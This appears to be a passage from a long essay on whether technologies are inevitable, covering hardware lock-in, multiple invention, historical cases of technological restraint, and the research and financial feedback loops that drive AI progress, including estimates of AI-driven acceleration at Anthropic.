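Lock-in is more plausible for the techniques that nearly all AI companies share. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out how to train them by the 1980s, but the networks became practical only after people adapted chips made for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same job with two such cores and four graphics chips.

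Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, and programmers have spent almost two decades writing code for its CUDA software. Each new program makes the chips more useful to the next buyer. Nvidia's profits also give other companies a reason to compete. In the financial year that ended in January 2026, it kept about 71 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of those chips. Small laboratories often cannot afford to rewrite their software for other chips, as companies that spend billions of dollars on computing can. If AI makes rewriting code much cheaper, this barrier will shrink for everyone.

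Even if Nvidia lost its lead, most leading language models might still be transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer compares each word with the words before it, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. But it can process many words at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Google's chips and those of most other Nvidia rivals are built for the same kind of calculation.

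This makes it hard to judge another design's potential. Suppose a new design needs 20% fewer calculations than the transformer, but runs them at half the speed because nobody has written efficient software for it. Training then takes 60% longer, and a company that judges the design by its first trial will drop it. Better software would have to bring it to 80% of the transformer's speed for training to take the same time.

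Work in 2025 and 2026 suggests that the transformer can change gradually. In *Kimi Linear* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI described a model in which three of every four layers keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of words. Moonshot reported that the model matched or beat an ordinary transformer trained in the same way and needed up to 75% less memory for long texts. Alibaba used a similar mix of layers in Qwen3-Next in 2025 and Qwen3.5 in 2026.

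Another Chinese company, MiniMax, went in the opposite direction. Its M1 model of June 2025 used a form of attention, the step in which a transformer compares words, that needs less computation, but its M2 model that October returned to full attention. Its engineers said the lighter form had done worse on complex reasoning and had less mature software. Only the software problem is a matter of lock-in, and further development could fix it.

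All these alternatives run on existing chips, and the mixed models keep some of the transformer's ordinary layers, so companies can try them without replacing everything at once. A design that needed a different kind of chip would be much harder to introduce, because few firms would make the chip before the design was proven, and no one could prove it at scale without the chip.

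## Whether the same technologies arrive whoever acts: simultaneous invention and attempts at restraint

Typewriters could have had a different keyboard, but some kind of typewriter would probably have appeared anyway. Determinists usually defend such claims by pointing to convergence, in which different people or societies independently develop the same technology. They add that governments often fail when they try to hold a technology back.

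### How common simultaneous invention is

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. At least six people claimed to have applied electric power to railways, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 such cases, which he called multiples. He thought many more went unrecorded because researchers drop a project when somebody else finishes it. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who gave up a set of questions after seeing other authors start on them.

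These lists leave out inventions that only one person made, so they cannot show how common multiples are. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate how many were missing. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The chance that exactly *k* men reach for a given apple is about 1/(*e* × *k*!), where *e* is about 2.718.

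| People who reach the same one | Apples, out of 1,000 | Discoveries on Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 8 |

A model based on chance alone matches most of the list, but it predicts fewer discoveries with six or more discoverers than the list contains. If the first row is also right, more than a third of the discoveries that were possible at the time were made by no one.

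The psychologist Dean Simonton tested this idea in several papers, one covering 579 multiples. In *Abstracts 1-199*, he reports that chance explained the pattern better than the ripeness of the times did, and that technical advance is "to a large measure indeterminate". Kelly, who puts Simonton's collection at 1,546 cases, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same curve. Kelly argues that if who discovers what is random, then inventors are interchangeable and their inventions were bound to come.

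The lists cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns discoveries that nobody made, which the lists don't include. Simonton later simulated several versions of the process. They all produced the same pattern of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made.

Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, started instead from about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looked for independent rivals to each. The result depends on what counts as a rival. The loosest definition includes anyone who described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, such as the physicist Julius Lilienfeld, who filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, when nobody could have built it. The strictest includes only people who succeeded or came close. Potter tried to exclude copying. Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber does not count, for example, because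 Hancock had examined a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collected studies of ordinary papers and patents, which give much lower figures.

| Group | What counts as a multiple | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Important inventions, 1800–1970 | Any independent description or attempt that could have worked | 55% |
| The same inventions | An independent success or near-success | 38% |
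| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams finish work on closely related proteins at about the same time | 2.9% |
| US patents issued 1999–2007 | The patent later blocks a similar application, which fails | At most about 8% in ten years |
| US patent applications, about 1996–2012 | A formal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |

Much of the gap probably reflects importance. Among protein structures, the most popular group attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one, and structures that looked likely to earn many citations drew more teams. A higher yearly chance that somebody else makes a discovery matters a lot over time. If that chance is 2.5%, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery within 20 years is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. If it is 10%, the figure falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the most fundamental discoveries are fairly sure to be made by somebody,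 but that lesser ones are not. Potter's list consists almost entirely of fundamental ones, and it cannot include any important invention that people missed.

### The telephone, aluminium and the jet engine

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat (a notice of an unfinished invention) for a very similar device. Barnett and colleagues report that Bell's papers were the fifth entry that day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. But Kelly writes that Gray applied three hours before Bell, and the two sides accused each other of plagiarism and bribery. Gray dropped his claim because his lawyer told him the telephone was not worth serious attention.

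Gray could therefore have replaced Bell as the inventor, but he might not have turned the telephone into a business. The telegraph company Western Union owned the rights to his invention and fought Bell's company over them until 1879. If Western Union had won, Americans would still have had telephones, perhaps as a sideline of the telegraph business.

Aluminium is a clearer case. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, both in their early twenties, independently produced the metal by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Smelters still use this method. Hall and Héroult had few alternatives, because aluminium oxide melts only above 2,000°C and few substances dissolve it at a lower temperature. The process also needs a great deal of electricity, and powerful generators had become available only in the previous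 decade or so, which explains the timing.

The jet engine's timing depended more on who was willing to pay. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent in 1930, but the Air Ministry showed little interest, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse for lack of a £5 fee. In Germany, the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel began supporting Hans von Ohain in 1936. Barnett and colleagues date the first runs of the two engines to March and April 1937, while Potter gives 1938 and 1939. By either account, the engines first ran within about a year of each other, at least seven years after Whittle described the idea. With proper funding in 1930, Britain might have had a jet engine much sooner.

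### What multiples leave open

When several people independently made the same invention, any one of them was replaceable, but the invention might still not have come if nobody had paid for that kind of work, since the same conditions usually encouraged all of them. Merton (1963) noted in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many others tried and failed. They therefore do not know how many people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely.

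Merton warned that a funder who wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication" could make a discovery "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Suppose each of ten independent teams has a 20% chance of solving a problem within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the funder pays for just one team, the chance is only 20%.

Merton also thought that multiples were compatible with genius. In his view, other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but it would have taken many people to make them all. By Kelly's account, the physicist Lord Kelvin took part in 30 multiples.

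When scientists can't communicate, their work becomes less similar. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which largely cut German and Austrian scientists off from those on the Allied side. Citations to work from the other side fell by 85%, and the two groups' topics became less alike every year until the war ended. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

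Even when people make the same discovery, they may use it differently. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently found a formula for working out whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. According to Kelly, four treated it as mere theory. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those helped to make the bomb.

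Some inventions arrive long after they become possible. The flying shuttle, a simple device that let one weaver make wide cloth, appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years. Ridley's example is the wheeled suitcase, which Bernard Sadow applied to patent only in 1970. A determinist can answer that few people wanted one before they had to walk long distances through airports. But if demand counts as a prerequisite, it is much harder to tell in advance when an invention's prerequisites are all in place.

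### Societies that developed apart

Barnett and colleagues also compare the Spanish with the Aztecs. Their ancestors had lived apart for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, yet both peoples had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, dyed cotton, the number zero, tax officials and professional armies. So much similarity is hard to explain unless some solutions work far better than others.

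However, the comparison includes fewer independent cases than it seems to. The Spanish had learned about zero from Arab mathematicians, who had learned about it from India. The societies of Europe, Asia and North Africa had exchanged techniques for thousands of years, so together they are closer to one case than to dozens. Technologies in the Americas also differed in important ways. Nobody there smelted iron, and the Aztecs edged their swords with volcanic glass. The Incas ruled millions of people without writing, using knotted cords to meet the same need for records that the Spanish had.

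Mesoamericans put wheels only on toys, and the usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago objects that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry goods on their backs. Carts would have been of little use on Andean roads, which were steep and often had steps. Drago's objection is stronger for the Maya, who had flat, paved causeways.

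Societies also lose techniques. Greeks of the second century BC built a geared device that tracked the sun and moon, and Drago notes that nobody made anything comparably complex until at least the fourteenth century. Roman concrete fell out of use for many centuries. A technique can disappear when nobody will pay for it any longer and its last practitioners have no pupils.

People did eventually have geared clocks and concrete again, after a gap of some 1,500 years. This fits Clancy's suspicion, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, that people can greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major kinds tend to turn up eventually.

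### How far language models depended on particular decisions

Drago argues that language models came early because of several unusual decisions. Google published the transformer in 2017 when it could have kept the design to itself. Wealthy donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 although most of its staff did not think it would succeed.

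Jack Clark joined OpenAI soon after it began and later co-founded Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls walking around OpenAI's office with Dario Amodei in the days of GPT-1 and GPT-2, feeling that they were "seeing around a corner others didn't know was there".

Other groups were not far behind OpenAI. In 2017 researchers at Baidu reported that errors fell predictably as they trained models on more data. In 2018, the year of GPT-1, the Allen Institute for AI introduced ELMo and Google introduced BERT. Like GPT-1, both learned from large amounts of ordinary text. Google had a conversational model called Meena by January 2020 but did not release it to the public. Without OpenAI, somebody would probably have built a large language model within a few years, but they might not have released it as a public chatbot.

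These groups also read one another's papers, so unlike Hall and Héroult, they did not work independently. Google could have delayed all its rivals at once by keeping the transformer secret. Drago claims that the decisions he lists brought general intelligence decades closer, citing how sharply experts have shortened their forecasts since 2020. The shorter forecasts are good evidence that the experts were surprised, but they do not show how long the work would have taken under other decisions.

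### Eight attempts to hold a technology back

If inventors are replaceable, anyone who wants to prevent a technology has to stop everyone who could invent it. Barnett and colleagues think this works only when the technology has a good substitute or its advantages come slowly. The table compares eight attempts to do this.

| Technology | Advantage to those who use it | Substitutes | Can others see a violation? | Who must hold back | What happened |
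|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | No equal weapon, but an ally may offer protection | Tests are easy to detect, small plants less so | Dozens of states | A treaty has limited their spread since 1970; nine states have them |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas, hydropower, and now wind and solar | Yes | Governments and utilities | Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and Germany in 2023; about 30 countries still use it |
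| Human cloning | Small and slow | Fertility treatment | Rarely | Clinics and laboratories | No confirmed birth since the cloning of a sheep in 1996 |
| Germline editing (changing genes that children inherit) | Slow | Screening embryos | Rarely | Clinics and laboratories | A Chinese scientist broke the restraint in 2018 and went to prison |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely | Any state with modern laboratories | A ban since 1975, which the Soviet Union secretly broke until the early 1990s |
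| Supersonic airliners | A few hours saved on long flights | Ordinary jets | Yes, they are very loud | A few manufacturers and airlines | The US banned overland flights in 1973 and ordered an end to the ban in 2025; no passenger service since 2003 |
| British textile machines | Very large | Much slower hand work | Rarely | Thousands of merchants and workers | An export ban from 1774 to 1843; Americans had working copies by about 1790 |
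| Strong encryption | Large, especially for online trade | Weaker encryption | Rarely | Anyone with a computer | US export controls largely ended in 2000, after the software had spread abroad |

Most of the cases fit the claim. Nuclear power and supersonic airliners had substitutes. Cloning and germline editing offered only advantages that would be slow to arrive, and cloning was also dangerous. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts.

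The controls on textile machines and encryption failed, as the claim predicts. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed for the United States having memorized the designs, and he soon had machines spinning in Rhode Island. Two centuries later, American companies could freely export software with 40-bit encryption keys but not 128-bit ones. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in about eight days on borrowed computers. Trying every 128-bit key at that speed would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Foreign customers wanted the stronger version, and programmers outside the United States could write it.

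In both failures, a single government tried to keep a technology from foreigners while its own citizens went on using it. The British, for example, spun cotton by machine throughout their ban. These cases show how hard it is to deny rivals something they want, but are weak evidence about agreements in which all the rivals hold back.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the claim. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states have undertaken or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990. This history supports Barnett and colleagues if they mean only that somebody will develop an overwhelming weapon, but contradicts them if they mean that every state able to have one will get it. American protection may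 have substituted for nuclear weapons in West Germany or South Korea, but Sweden and South Africa belonged to no nuclear alliance.

People also have some control over whether substitutes are available. The United States offered its allies protection partly so that they would not build their own nuclear bombs, and subsidies helped make solar power a cheap substitute for coal.

The cases also fit a different explanation, that restraint lasts when violations are easy to see and few people have to cooperate. A nuclear weapon needs rare materials and large plants, whereas anyone could copy encryption software in private. Biological weapons help to distinguish the two explanations, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and then expanded its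 programme in secret. A substitute was evidently not enough to stop a government that expected not to be caught. Human cloning is evidence against the explanation based on visibility, since it would be easy to hide and, as far as anyone knows, has still not happened.

### How selective the list is

These eight famous cases are not a random sample. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but says many need much more study. The candidates include weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

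Such a list could understate or overstate how common restraint is. People forget technologies that nobody built, so many cases may be missing. But some abandoned projects would have failed anyway, and dropping those was not much of a sacrifice. Maas includes early electric cars, which he says lost ground because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but their batteries also limited their range. By contrast, he reports that people in England left mechanised sawmills unused for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

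AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for technologies that people resisted despite strong incentives to pursue them. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), its co-founder Katja Grace mentions vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, though no treaty required this and antibiotics are only a partial substitute. One cautious, influential regulator can therefore hold back a technology for decades, even if many people may die as a result.

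Maas found that states and companies were more likely to hold back when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. He judged these conditions to be absent or weaker for AI.

### Delay, limited spread and permanent absence

Restraint may delay a technology, limit how many people it reaches, or prevent it from ever arriving. Arguments about whether restraint "works" often confuse these three results.

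Permanent absence is the hardest to establish because a technology that is absent today could still be developed later. The United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, and for decades everyone seemed to have given up on the technology. In October 2025 Russia announced that it had flown one for 14,000 kilometres. Human cloning is still absent, but it began to look feasible only about 30 years ago.

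Limiting the spread of a technology can matter even if its inventors keep it. Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, while 30 would form 435. Some pairs are far more dangerous than others, so the risk would not necessarily grow in proportion, but there would be many more chances for an accident or a misjudgement.

A delay is useful if something else improves in the meantime. Suppose a new technology carries a 1% chance of disaster every year until engineers perfect a safeguard, 30 years from now. If people adopt the technology today, the chance of a disaster before the safeguard is ready is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If they wait 20 years, the chance falls to about 10%, but they go without the technology's benefits for those 20 years, as patients did while regulators barred the strep A trials. This calculation assumes that work on the safeguard continues during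 the delay. If engineers can learn to build it only by working with the technology itself, the delay moves the same risk to a later generation.

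## Which feedback loops drive AI development, and what limits them

How much a delay to AI could achieve depends on what keeps the technology improving. In one feedback loop, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In another, investors who expect profits pay for the computing power used to produce better models, which raise expectations further. Shortages of chips and electricity work against these loops, as do people who object to data centres or to the pace of development.

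### When research speeds itself up

The standard way to model the research loop adapts an equation that the American economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of *S* = *a* × *R*^λ ÷ *S*^β

*S* is the level of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. *R* is research effort and *a* is a constant. λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. For the same effort, software that is twice as good improves at 71% of the earlier rate if β is 0.5, and at 54% if β is 0.9.

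While people did all the research, companies had to keep hiring to keep progress from slowing. If research effort grew by 20% a year, software would eventually improve by about 24% a year (0.6 ÷ 0.5 × 20%) in the first case and 13% in the second.

AI changes this once it can do the research itself. If research effort rises in proportion to the software level *S*, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(λ − β), and each doubling of *S* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates only when λ is greater than β. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes six months.

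| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4.5 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 39 months |
| All ten together | 3.7 years | 15.1 years |

In the left-hand column, the doublings shorten so quickly that any number of them would fit into seven and a half years. No real software can improve without limit, so some factor that the equation leaves out would have to stop the process before then.

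The right-hand column also involves positive feedback. If research effort stayed constant, each doubling would take 1.87 times as long as the last. AI's help makes the doublings considerably shorter than that, but progress still slows down. Evidence that AI makes researchers more productive is therefore not enough to show that progress will keep accelerating.

The outcome depends on the ratio of λ to β, which is 1.2 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the ratio at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually detailed records. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed estimates for several kinds of software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that the ratio for AI is probably above 1. But in a companion paper, Davidson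 and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With λ still at 0.6, each doubling would take 1.87 times as long as the last if the ratio were 0.4, and 0.74 times as long if it were 3.6. Most of the historical data also come from periods when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together, so the data are little help in predicting what happens if only one grows.

### When experiments are the bottleneck

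AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Suppose a researcher spends six days of a ten-day project thinking and writing code, and the other four waiting for experiments. If AI makes the researcher ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 days, which is only about 2.2 times faster. The project would still take at least four days however fast the researcher worked.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which this limit is weaker. The rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, counting only the computing power a company uses for research. Increasing labour alone tenfold makes progress 3.5 times as fast, while increasing both tenfold makes it ten times as fast.

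These weights would stop the loop from accelerating in the first worked case. If λ is 0.6 for labour and computing power combined, labour's exponent is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. That is below 0.5, so if computing power stays fixed, each doubling takes 1.13 times as long as the last, rather than 0.93 times. AI could ease the shortage of computing power by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Companies can also buy more chips, which makes the research loop partly dependent on the financial one.

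Hard problems can limit AI even when computing power is available. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave six of them up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 separate improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved on that by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 on each further 1%, so they would have gained about 4% for $10,000. That estimate is very uncertain, and newer models may do better, but the test shows that AI struggles to make progress where people have already found the easy improvements.

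### Measuring the acceleration at Anthropic

Outsiders got their best look at the research loop when Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff for about eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if it were really 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

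The news site Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though METR considered this number very uncertain. METR also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. For example, if an index normally rises by 10 points a year but rose by only 7 during the comparison period, a later rise of 14 points in a year would be double the rate in that period but only 1.4 times the normal rate.

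Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said on X that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

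Some of the acceleration may have come from a one-time change in method. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures of AI ability and found it on three, starting at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The exception was a measure that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. METR also thought that causes other than AI's help had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, according to a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

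### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled a company's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly through better software and partly because companies train them with more computing power. Suppose each has contributed half of past progress. If training power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally to software progress, and the number of experiments stays the same, that takes nine times as much labour.

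Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates a range of four to nine times for this step. She then raises the figure to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and people cannot hire fast enough to compensate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, so their agreement with Cotra's figure lends it little support.

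Kwa (2026) uses code output to estimate a lower bound on how much AI has raised researchers' productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line was as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding tools alone more than doubled what each researcher achieved. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. For instance, AI may write longer code to do the same job.

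Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it, but a company can also increase the computing power it uses for experiments. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

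That makes AI's direct contribution smaller, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the loop. If the company bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, those chips are part of how AI speeds up its own development. They also matter to anyone who wants to slow the process, because a government can count chips far more easily than it can measure how much AI helps a programmer. Tadepalli therefore favours rules that limit computing power for research.

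### A sudden improvement in prediction

OpenAI published a different measure of progress in November 2026. Before a language model is trained to converse or solve problems, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well successive models predict unseen code from the company's codebase. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. A recent model scored about 0.76, or 47%, and began to solve open problems in mathematics.

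*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity scores. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Improving from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate but takes about one at the new rate.

AI probably did not cause most of this acceleration. Pachocki attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, proposes more specifically that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this kind of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, progress was unusually slow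 before the fix and unusually fast just after it, so neither rate is a good guide to the next few years.

The measure also has technical limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, another post by Mowshowitz, notes that OpenAI has only a small amount of unseen code to test on and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is partly an artefact. The measure misses everything that happens after the prediction stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same log-perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

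Pachocki thinks AI's own contribution could grow very quickly. Researchers in machine learning have often missed simple ideas for years, and once OpenAI's models were good enough, they solved one mathematical problem after another. He thinks a similarly rapid series of discoveries about training is conceivable as soon as 2027. But mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, and he accepts that research on training depends more on experiments.

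### Real work and rival forecasts

Whether AI can take over research also depends on how well it does work that is harder to score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

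That result is compatible with a large acceleration. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists researchers instead of working alone, and an assistant whose drafts always need correction can still save a lot of time. But the time people spend correcting drafts limits the pace, much as experiments do. If someone needs two hours to check and finish work that used to take ten, AI can make them at most five times as productive, however quickly it writes the draft.

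In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Forecasters often look at the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. According to Naam, the length of the tasks that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than these forecasts predicted. Naam also finds that the gap between benchmarks and messy work is widening, which suggests that messy work isn't simply lagging by a year or two.

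Forecasters who have seen much of the same evidence still disagree widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario "AI 2027", all the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. Their estimates of the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

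Erdil, who helped estimate the ratio for Stockfish and co-founded Mechanize, expects a much longer wait. In a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. So someone can agree with the Mechanize essay that full automation is inevitable and still expect it to take many years.

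Some of the gap between the dates comes from the definitions, because replacing AI researchers is easier than automating all work. The rest depends on questions that the Anthropic data cannot yet settle. Cotra points out that extending a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, but this assumes that the returns to AI's research effort stay ahead of the growing difficulty of finding ideas. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in its conclusion. A company that doubled its pace in one year could fit either column of the table above.

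### Money, chips and expectations

Revenue drives part of the financial loop. Better models bring in more customers, whose payments buy computing power for the next models. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026.

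The total can accelerate, as it appears to in those figures, even if no company's growth rate rises. According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 that triples every year, and another starts with 10 that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. The trend can continue only if Anthropic keeps up its pace as a much larger company.

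Investment also depends on revenue that companies have not yet earned. Global private investment in AI rose by 127.5% in 2025 to $344.7 billion, according to Timcke's *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*. By mid-2026 Anthropic was worth about $965 billion, some 20 times its annual recurring revenue of $47 billion. Investors pay that much only if they expect far higher earnings later.

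Once investors expect a lot from a company, it can raise money cheaply, buy more chips and train a better model, which gives investors reason to expect even more. Vertesi and colleagues describe how this spreads beyond investors. After ChatGPT's success, entrepreneurs, academics and charities began to present their work as AI work because AI was attracting the funding, and other funders followed for fear of being left behind.

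Companies can also raise one another's apparent sales. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion more in sales and its share price rises, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. This may work out well if the AI company later finds enough customers, but otherwise the chipmaker loses its investment and a buyer.

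In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread, according to the Reuters report *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank also thought share prices looked stretched on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

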